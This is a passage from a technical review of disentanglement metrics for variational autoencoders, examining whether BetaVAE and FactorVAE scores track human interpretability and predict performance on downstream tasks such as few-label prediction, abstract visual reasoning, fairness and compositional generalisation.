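A high BetaVAE or FactorVAE score is not direct evidence that people can understand a representation, because no person takes part in either test. Higgins and colleagues still wrote that the BetaVAE score captures interpretability "due to the use of a simple classifier". They argued that if a code stores each factor separately, even a linear classifier can recognise the factors, whatever else changes in the image. This shows that a linear classifier can easily use the information, but whether a person can is a separate question that depends on what "interpretable" means.

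### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The word could mean any of these:

- A dimension matches a factor on the researchers' list.
- A person can say what a dimension does.
- A person can use the dimensions to predict or control the images that the decoder draws.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test only the match with the list, and they test it loosely. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, give a much stricter version. They call a dimension $z_i$ fully interpretable with respect to a factor $y_k$ if it shares no information with the other dimensions and

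$$I(z_i; y_k) = H(z_i) = H(y_k),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The dimension and the factor then determine each other exactly. The earlier code that rotates two factors by 44° fails this condition badly, since neither dimension determines either factor, yet it gets 100% on both scores.

Even an exact match doesn't guarantee that a person can control the output. Suppose that a dimension stores the six scales in dSprites in the order 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. It determines the scale exactly, so it meets the condition above, and it stays constant whenever the tester fixes scale, so it lowers neither score. Someone moving a slider for this dimension would soon notice that it changes the size, but would have to memorise the order to use it. (A trained VAE is unlikely to learn such a jumbled order, because neighbouring codes usually produce similar images.)

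A person may also be able to describe a dimension that matches no single factor. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that changing one dimension turned an elderly man into a younger woman. This change is easy to describe, but the dimension would count as entangled if age and gender were listed as separate factors.

### What a latent traversal shows

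Researchers usually judge what a dimension does from a latent traversal. They encode an image, change one dimension in steps, often from −3 to 3, while keeping the others fixed, and look at the decoded images. A traversal is therefore evidence about the decoder, while both scores depend only on the encoder. Replacing a trained decoder with a random one would make the traversals meaningless but leave both scores unchanged.

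A less artificial mismatch can arise when a code stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, as the original β-VAE appeared to do on dSprites. Suppose the encoded image has a cosine of 0.8. If a traversal changes the sine and keeps the cosine fixed, only the codes with sines of 0.6 and −0.6 correspond to real angles. The decoder has to produce images for the other codes even though they match no angle. Even if it used only the direction of the point (cosine, sine), moving the sine from −1 to 1 would turn the shape through about 103° of the full 360°. Neither score penalises this way of storing an angle, but a person using a slider to change one latent variable could not rotate the shape fully.

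A poorly trained encoder could also lower both scores by assigning images to the wrong codes, even if the decoder draws a clean change for every dimension.

A traversal starts from only one image, and a dimension may act differently on a different image. Kim and Mnih thought traversals were useful mainly for revealing failures. For example, the traversals of their β-VAE with a BetaVAE score of 100% show that none of its dimensions rotates the shape.

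Some researchers have automated the inspection:

- *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) describes a test that changes one part of the code, decodes the result and runs a classifier on it. Ideally, only one of the classifier's predictions changes.
- *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) swaps some of the dimensions between two examples, decodes them, and uses a pretrained model to judge which factor changed. The paper notes that matching dimensions to factors by hand is slow and can give worse results.
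- Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, start from pairs of images that a model generates by varying one dimension. They measure how closely the images are tied to the dimension that varied, which needs no list of factors. They report that this agrees well with existing measures that do need one.

These tests examine the decoder, which the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores leave out, but they still use a machine, rather than a person, to identify which dimension varied. A dimension that the machine can identify may still lack a simple meaning. For example, one dimension might move an object right and enlarge it, while another moves it right and shrinks it. A single pair of images is enough to tell them apart, although both dimensions mix position with size.

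### Do the scores agree with visual judgement?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from researchers inspecting their own models. As mentioned earlier, the β that looked best by eye closely matched the β with the best BetaVAE score. Higgins and colleagues also found that the β-VAE looked better and scored higher than the ordinary VAE. In the ordinary VAE, all but one of the informative dimensions encoded at least two factors.

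Fil and colleagues wrote in their 2021 replication that the BetaVAE score tends to be very high and does not correlate well with human judgement. They compared traversals from two of their own models with reprinted traversals from the original β-VAE. All three models had nearly perfect scores, but only about two of the five dimensions shown looked well learnt, and even those might have been entangled.

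Fil and colleagues suggest that the missing-factor fault could explain the gap, but it can't be the whole explanation. An ideal code that captured two of four factors and nothing about the others would have a BetaVAE score of only 75%. For the score to be nearly 100%, the other dimensions must have carried some information that the linear classifier could use, even though the traversals looked poor.

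The two teams also disagreed about the same pictures. Higgins and colleagues called their β-VAE's representation "good (while not perfect)" and identified dimensions for x-position, y-position, scale and rotation. Fil and colleagues judged its disentanglement to be quite low, perhaps partly because they expected to see shape as well. Neither team recruited independent judges or calculated a correlation, so this comparison is weak evidence about how well the score matches human judgement in general.

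Chen and colleagues looked for disagreements between the BetaVAE score and MIG by training 200 β-VAE models with different values of β and different starting weights, then ranking them by each measure. The two measures mostly agreed about the best models. The model they disagreed about most had a relatively high BetaVAE score, although only scale appeared to be disentangled. Two of its dimensions both rotated the shape, and their traversals mirrored each other. A person could probably describe both as rotation, so this duplication hinders understanding less than the mixing in the other dimensions does.

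For the FactorVAE score, Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, give a more complicated case. They trained six kinds of VAE on a simulated version of MPI3D and computed five measures for each. They divided each measure by its highest value and added the results, so the maximum sum is 5:

| Training method | FactorVAE score | Sum of five measures |
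|---|---|---|
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.587 | 4.351 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.584 | 4.023 |
| Info-VAE | 0.523 | 4.591 |
| β-VAE | 0.501 | 4.599 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.458 | 4.706 |
| FactorVAE | 0.449 | 4.611 |

No model looked truly disentangled on visual inspection. DIP-VAE-II had promising traversals and used about twice as many dimensions as the others, but it had the lowest sum. Abdi and colleagues concluded that all five measures were inadequate. Their results support the FactorVAE score more than this conclusion suggests, because it placed DIP-VAE-II a close second and its ranking was almost the reverse of the ranking by sum. But DIP-VAE-II's high placement may be partly luck, since a code with more active dimensions has more chances to get votes right by chance. Abdi and colleagues also searched only a small range of settings, so their study is a poor basis for ranking the methods.

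Other researchers report that scores and traversals agree:

- *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) compared encoders trained on several tasks at once with encoders trained on one task and with untrained ones. The multi-task encoders had the best disentanglement results and also the most informative traversals. On 3D Shapes, traversals for a single-task encoder changed only the colour of the background wall.
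- *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) adapts the FactorVAE score to use directions in the code instead of single dimensions, and calls the result the PCA FactorVAE metric. On 3D Shapes, a model called AVAE had cleaner traversals than a β-TCVAE, which mixed object colour with scale and wall colour with orientation. The paper takes this as support for the AVAE's better scores.

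Locatello and colleagues compared two models, described earlier, that looked alike but had very different MIGs. This is a reason to be cautious about MIG, not about the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. They also say that disentanglement might make representations easier to interpret, but they did not test this.

### Testing understanding with human participants

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could control a model's output. They knew of no earlier work that compared disentanglement measures with human understanding.

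Each participant saw a starting image, a target image and a slider for each dimension. Moving a slider immediately changed the starting image, and participants tried to make it match the target. The two images had to agree on 90% of their active pixels, or 75% for handwritten digits. Participants could skip a question after 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for digits. The researchers recorded how many questions people solved, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders, the remaining error over time, and how difficult they rated the task from 1 to 7.

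The study used dSprites and a set of artificial curves called Sinelines, in which each curve is a straight line plus a wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

For both datasets, participants used three models with five dimensions each. The ground-truth model had the true factors as its sliders. The other two were an ordinary VAE and a plain autoencoder, a similar pair of networks trained without the KL term. Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty did the slider task, 15 for each dataset, and the other 60 did a simpler task for comparison.

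| Dataset and model | DCI Disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

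On both datasets, people solved far more questions with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder, and the difference remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE came in between, as it did on both disentanglement measures. This is good evidence that people can control a perfectly disentangled model more easily than a badly entangled one, but much weaker evidence about models in between, as most trained VAEs are, because the study tested only one such model on each dataset.

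A single score can miss differences in how easily people understand a representation. The Sinelines and dSprites VAEs both had a DCI Disentanglement of 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE much harder to understand. In interviews, three graduate students described their thinking as they worked, and their comments suggest that the sliders explain the difference. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for slope and height, while two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, which confused the student who used it.

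Ross and colleagues did not compute the BetaVAE or FactorVAE score, but both scores can miss the kind of mixing that causes diagonal movement. If a code rotated x-position and y-position by 30° and stored the other factors cleanly, both scores would be 100%, even though each position slider would move the shape diagonally.

### Why looking at traversals is not enough

In the simpler task, participants guessed whether one hidden dimension of an image was low, medium or high. They saw the image alongside either traversals of that dimension or groups of example images. This task did not clearly distinguish the models. On Sinelines, people who saw the groups of examples were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground-truth model.

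The interviews showed that people could answer by matching pictures without working out what the dimension did. The ground-truth model also had a disadvantage, because rotations near 0 and near 2π look the same but counted as low and high. The layout of the traversals mattered too. People struggled with x-position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, but were almost always right about y-position. These results are a reason to be cautious about the visual comparisons above, since a viewer can match a traversal easily and still learn little from it.

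### The handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 105 more participants from Mechanical Turk. Each of them used one of seven models. These are the results for the five methods with five continuous dimensions or, for the two methods that separate digit identity, a mixture of continuous and discrete ones:

| Training method | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
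|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

With the larger, ten-dimensional codes, people solved 35% of the questions for the autoencoder and 71% for the β-TCVAE with labels. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved no questions. They kept only 42% of participants for this autoencoder and 88% for the β-TCVAE with labels.

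Ross and colleagues concluded that methods known to improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models easier to understand on real data. The β-TCVAE results give this modest support. The β-TCVAE beat the autoencoder by 24 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which would not be significant after the study's strict correction. It also had the largest reconstruction error, so it could produce a smaller variety of images, which may have made the targets easier to find by trial and error. The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder.

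Ten students tried three of the models in interviews. Nine found the model that had digit labels in training the easiest to understand and label, largely because it let them choose the digit directly. Students who worked with five dimensions gave that control nearly identical names, such as "number" and "digit". They could also name one dimension of the β-TCVAE trained without labels, but they did not seem to agree on what it does, as their names included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1".

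### What later studies have measured

No published human study appears to have tested whether models with higher BetaVAE or FactorVAE scores are easier for people to understand. Two recent papers study related questions:

- *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) compares disentanglement with interpretability in five recommendation models on four datasets. It measures interpretability with feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output, and uses no human judges for this.
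- *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three user studies, with 23, 22 and 21 participants, on models that link images and text. In one of them, people saw an image with two lists of five concepts and chose the list they preferred as an explanation. A preference between explanations doesn't show whether anyone could predict or control a model's output.

The missing experiment would be practical because Ross and colleagues published the code for their slider task, and Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 trained models. Researchers could choose models with low, middling and high scores and measure how well people control each one. The experiment would need several models at each level, including some that have the same score but mix the factors differently.

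### Whose factors are they?

The best defence of the two scores is that testing with known factors is a sensible first check. If an encoder can't separate position from size in simple drawings, where the right answer is known, there is little reason to trust its dimensions on photographs. Kim and Mnih, who wanted a way to measure disentanglement without known factors, similarly thought that a reliable score based on known ones could serve as a "gold standard" for testing such a measure.

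The main objection is that the researchers choose the factors. Higgins and colleagues state as an assumption that the true factors are interpretable, so the BetaVAE score takes its interpretability from the list and can't test it. Take the earlier example of position $a$ and size $b$, and their mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. A tester could put either pair on the list:

| Code | Both scores if the list is position and size | Both scores if the list is the two mixtures |
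|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 100% | 50% (chance) |
| The two mixtures | 50% (chance) | 100% |

Most people would find position and size easier to understand, but the procedures treat the two lists identically, whether they use a linear classifier or a majority vote.

The objection matters little in practice for dSprites, because hardly anyone would dispute that position and size are natural descriptions. It matters more for data without an obvious list of factors. Kim and Mnih warned that human labels may be inconsistent or leave out factors that people find hard to identify. MNIST has labels for the digits but no agreed list of the ways handwriting varies, so neither score could have been computed for most of the dimensions the students tried to name.

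## Do high-scoring representations work better on later tasks?

Even a representation that nobody can interpret may be a useful input for another model. Researchers call the tasks of that second model downstream tasks, and they expected disentanglement to help with them in four ways:

- A model could learn a task from fewer labelled examples.
- A representation learned on one set of images could transfer to another.
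- A model that had seen red squares and blue circles could cope with a red circle.
- A prediction about one factor could ignore the others, which might make it fairer.

The evidence that high-scoring representations help is strongest for learning certain reasoning tasks faster and weakest for generalizing to new combinations of factors. Most of it comes from comparing models that differ in several ways, so it seldom shows that disentanglement caused the benefit.

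### Predicting factors from a few labels

In the simplest test, Locatello and colleagues took the models from their large study and trained a separate classifier to predict each factor's value from the representation, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled images. They then averaged the accuracies. They used both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

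They also divided the accuracy with 100 labels by the accuracy with 10,000, and called the result statistical efficiency. If disentanglement reduced the need for labels, high-scoring representations should have had higher ratios.

| Measure | Link with accuracy | Link with statistical efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores | Positive on the versions of dSprites, and to some degree on 3D Shapes; weak or absent elsewhere | No reliable link |
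| MIG and DCI Disentanglement | Same pattern | Positive with boosted trees on 3D Shapes, and to some extent on Cars3D |
| Modularity | No consistent link | No reliable link |

Locatello and colleagues concluded that higher disentanglement scores do not reliably lead to better sample efficiency. They added that few of their models were well disentangled, so models trained with labels might give a different result.

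The ratio can be a misleading measure of efficiency. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios only because they had low accuracy at every sample size. A representation that reaches 22% accuracy with 100 labels and 25% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.88, while one that goes from 60% to 90% has a ratio of 0.67. The ratio can also fail to reflect a real benefit. If one representation goes from 60% to 80% and another from 66% to 88%, both have a ratio of 0.75, but the second is more accurate with the same 100 labels.

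### More information or a better arrangement?

The link with accuracy has a simpler possible explanation, which is that high-scoring representations contain more information. Take ideal codes for dSprites that give each encoded factor its own dimension, and suppose that a classifier reads those factors perfectly and guesses the rest:

| Factors in the code | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | Average accuracy |
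|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All but orientation | 100% | 80% | 80.5% |
| All but orientation and shape | 80% | 60% | 67.2% |

The FactorVAE score and the accuracy fall together, although none of these codes is entangled. Locatello and colleagues couldn't rule out this explanation.

For logistic regression, there is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the arrangement matters much. Suppose that a rotation $R$ mixes the dimensions of a code $z$. A classifier with weights $w$ can rotate its weights too, and

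$$(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w\cdot z, \qquad \|Rw\| = \|w\|.$$

Rotating a disentangled code can't change the accuracy of logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, at any sample size, because the weights can rotate with the code and leave both the predictions and the penalty unchanged. Rotation can affect boosted trees, because each split uses only one dimension. This fits the results on 3D Shapes, where the gain in efficiency appeared with trees. However, Locatello and colleagues also used boosted trees to compute DCI Disentanglement, so the shared method may explain part of the link between that score and the trees' performance.

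### Abstract visual reasoning

A task that requires comparing factors might benefit more from having them in separate dimensions. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the model must choose the missing image from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. For example, the objects in a row might all have the same colour, with a different colour for each row.

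They trained 360 encoders on 3D Shapes and a modified dSprites, using six variants of four VAE methods with six settings and five seeds each. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each encoder's representations, 3,600 in all. These networks' average accuracy reached about 80% on dSprites and 90% on 3D Shapes.

During the first 20,000 training steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on both datasets. DCI Disentanglement correlated slightly less strongly, and MIG and SAP relatively weakly. By 100,000 steps, none of the measures correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error had become a much better predictor.

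This is the best result for the two scores on any downstream task, but "few samples" here still means a large number of puzzles. Each step used 32 new ones, so 20,000 steps used 640,000. The puzzles also closely resemble the procedures used to compute the scores, because both require detecting which factor stays constant across several images. A high score may therefore predict success on this task better than on most others.

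Van Steenkiste and colleagues compared the FactorVAE score with reconstruction error to check whether the information in the codes explained the result. The FactorVAE score predicted accuracy early in training much better, even among the half of the networks with the best final accuracy. Most reconstructions were also good, which suggests that the codes contained similar information. But reconstruction error is a rough measure of information about the factors, because confusing a small ellipse with a small square changes only a few pixels.

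*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle test on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of related images. Lower encoder training loss correlated with better reasoning, but again only when the reasoning network had been trained on relatively few puzzles.

Nai, Wen and colleagues later challenged the original interpretation in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. Across several datasets, training methods and reasoning networks, they found that how much information a representation contained about the factors predicted performance better than how disentangled it was. They argue that more disentangled representations also tend to be more informative, and that this explains the earlier correlations. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that abstract reasoning needs one dimension per factor, but disentanglement could still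 speed up learning.

### Fairness

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, treated one factor as the target of a prediction and another as sensitive, meaning that it should not affect how often the classifier makes each prediction. The classifier never received the sensitive factor's value. They measured unfairness as

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\mid s)\big),$$

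where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $S$ is the set of sensitive values, and TV is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, suppose that a classifier labels 50% of small sprites and 30% of large ones as ellipses, and everything else as squares. If the two sizes are equally common, 40% of all its predictions are "ellipse", and its unfairness is 0.1.

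The study used 12,600 existing models on seven datasets and tested every pair of factors with boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples. The target and the sensitive factor were always independent, yet the average unfairness of a representation reached 15–25% on five datasets. All the disentanglement measures except Modularity consistently correlated with lower unfairness. DCI Disentanglement had the strongest correlation, followed by MIG, the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and SAP.

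Accuracy also complicates this result. A classifier that never makes a mistake has zero unfairness here, because its predictions match the target, which is independent of the sensitive factor. More generally, if the sensitive values are equally common and the error rate is $e$, unfairness can't exceed $2e$. So a representation can be fairer just because it makes the target easier to predict.

To account for this, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. They subtracted the neighbours' average disentanglement score and average unfairness from the model's own values, then correlated the differences. The correlations were weaker but mostly remained, except on 3D Shapes for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores and on SmallNORB for MIG, DCI Disentanglement and SAP.

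This adjustment is the most careful attempt in these large studies to remove the effect of accuracy, and its result suggests that disentanglement plays some role. But accuracy alone was a good guide for choosing a fair classifier. The classifier that best predicted the target was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. The sensitive factors in the study, such as an object's colour, also never depended on the target, whereas sensitive characteristics of real people often do.

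### New combinations of familiar factors

*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes a VAE that could reconstruct handwritten digits with combinations of features left out of its training set, such as thick sevens. This early result was promising, but the experiment didn't compare models with different degrees of disentanglement.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made that comparison with ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAE models. They removed images from dSprites and 3D Shapes in three ways, then asked the models to reconstruct what was missing. On dSprites, the tests were:

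- **One combination:** They divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them, a set of small ellipses near one corner.
- **A range of combinations:** They removed every square from the right half of the image, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **New values:** They removed everything from the right half.

All the models passed the first test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. Entangled models tended to produce a blob where the missing square should have been, while more disentangled ones produced a shape from the training data.

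Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that received the true factor values directly, and it failed the two harder tests too. They measured disentanglement with Eastwood and Williams's method, not the BetaVAE or FactorVAE score. But a code made of the true factor values would get 100% on both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, so the decoder's failure shows that even a perfect score does not guarantee success on new combinations.

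Reconstruction may give a network little reason to use the factors separately, so they tried a task that requires it. The model received two images and had to change one property of the first to match the second, for instance by giving it the second image's shape. Lower errors are better:

| Removed from training | Disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
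| One combination | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| New values | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The task produced highly disentangled codes, but the pattern of success and failure was the same.

These tests mostly concern the decoder, which neither score examines. Mahon and colleagues tested the encoder by training classifiers to recognise shape and size from the code, then testing them on combinations of shape and size that were absent from the training data. Accuracy was often no better than chance. The same kinds of model did well on unseen images when the test set was chosen at random, so the new combinations caused the low accuracy.

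*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) found a correlation of 0.63 between DCI Disentanglement and performance, but the disentanglement models still did worse than ordinary supervised networks on factor values outside the training range or combinations missing from the training data. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) notes that this study covered 17 learning approaches, so the problem wasn't limited to VAEs.

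A later experiment helps to explain the failures. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw a blurred spot from separate x and y coordinates. The training images included every x and every y, but no spots in a central square. When asked for a spot in the square, the network drew several spots, apparently by overlaying training images with a similar x or a similar y. The network's later layers had mixed the two coordinates.

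The network did generalise when Liang and colleagues changed its architecture or training data to make it draw each coordinate separately in pixel space. Separate factors can support new combinations, but only if the rest of the network keeps them separate. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the broader relationship between disentanglement and generalisation an open debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes it as unclear.

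### Larger models and real images

Studies of real images have mostly used other measures, because both scores need matched images with known factors. *Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) found that an encoder trained on synthetic images keeps some disentanglement when it is transferred to real ones.

*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) extends this approach with DINO, a large pretrained vision model. The researchers trained a smaller model on DINO's features instead of raw pixels, and the smaller model kept its disentanglement after transfer to microscope images. Its MIG was 40.18%, compared with 3% for DINO's features. Some of that gap may arise because DINO's code has many more dimensions, and MIG falls when several dimensions share a factor. A higher MIG also doesn't by itself make a classifier more accurate, because MIG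 measures how the code is arranged.

*FlowComposer* (2026) reports a more direct test on three photographic datasets. The task is to recognise new pairings of an attribute and an object, such as a wet dog after training on wet cats and dry dogs. The system performed clearly worse on all three datasets when trained without the module that separates attributes from objects.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one component and kept the pretrained network and training procedure the same. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement. With or without the module, the part of the system meant for attributes could identify objects far better than chance, and the part meant for objects could do the same for attributes, so the module may have helped in some other way. On some datasets, the module also removed useful information when it separated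 attributes from objects too aggressively.

Disentanglement may also reduce performance in recommendation systems. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* cites earlier work in which disentanglement reduced downstream performance, and attributes the reduction to the constraints that disentanglement places on training.

### What a controlled test would vary

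Comparing trained models can't easily distinguish the effect of how a code arranges the factors from the effect of how much information it holds about them, because training changes both. Raising β, for example, may separate the factors but also remove some of them from the code. A controlled test would change the arrangement and the amount of information independently.

A researcher could start with the true factor values, scale them to the same variance, and rotate two of them by a chosen angle. The rotation is reversible, so it changes the arrangement without losing any information. Deleting a different factor would do the opposite. With four factors and a rotation of 45°, the ideal scores are:

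| Code | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | Can a classifier recover all four factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors separate | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Two factors mixed | 75% | 75% | Yes, with enough labels |
| One factor missing | 100% | 75% | No |
| Two mixed and another missing | 75% | 50% | No |

(The two mixed factors must have the same distribution.) The second and third codes have the same FactorVAE score but very different limits on how well they can do on a downstream task.

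The test should also vary the number of labels, the task and the type of downstream model, with several random seeds for each. It should use the rotation angle to measure mixing, since neither score changes for rotations of less than 45°. If accuracy with few labels fell as the angle increased, while accuracy with many labels stayed the same, this would be direct evidence that separating the factors reduces the number of labels needed.
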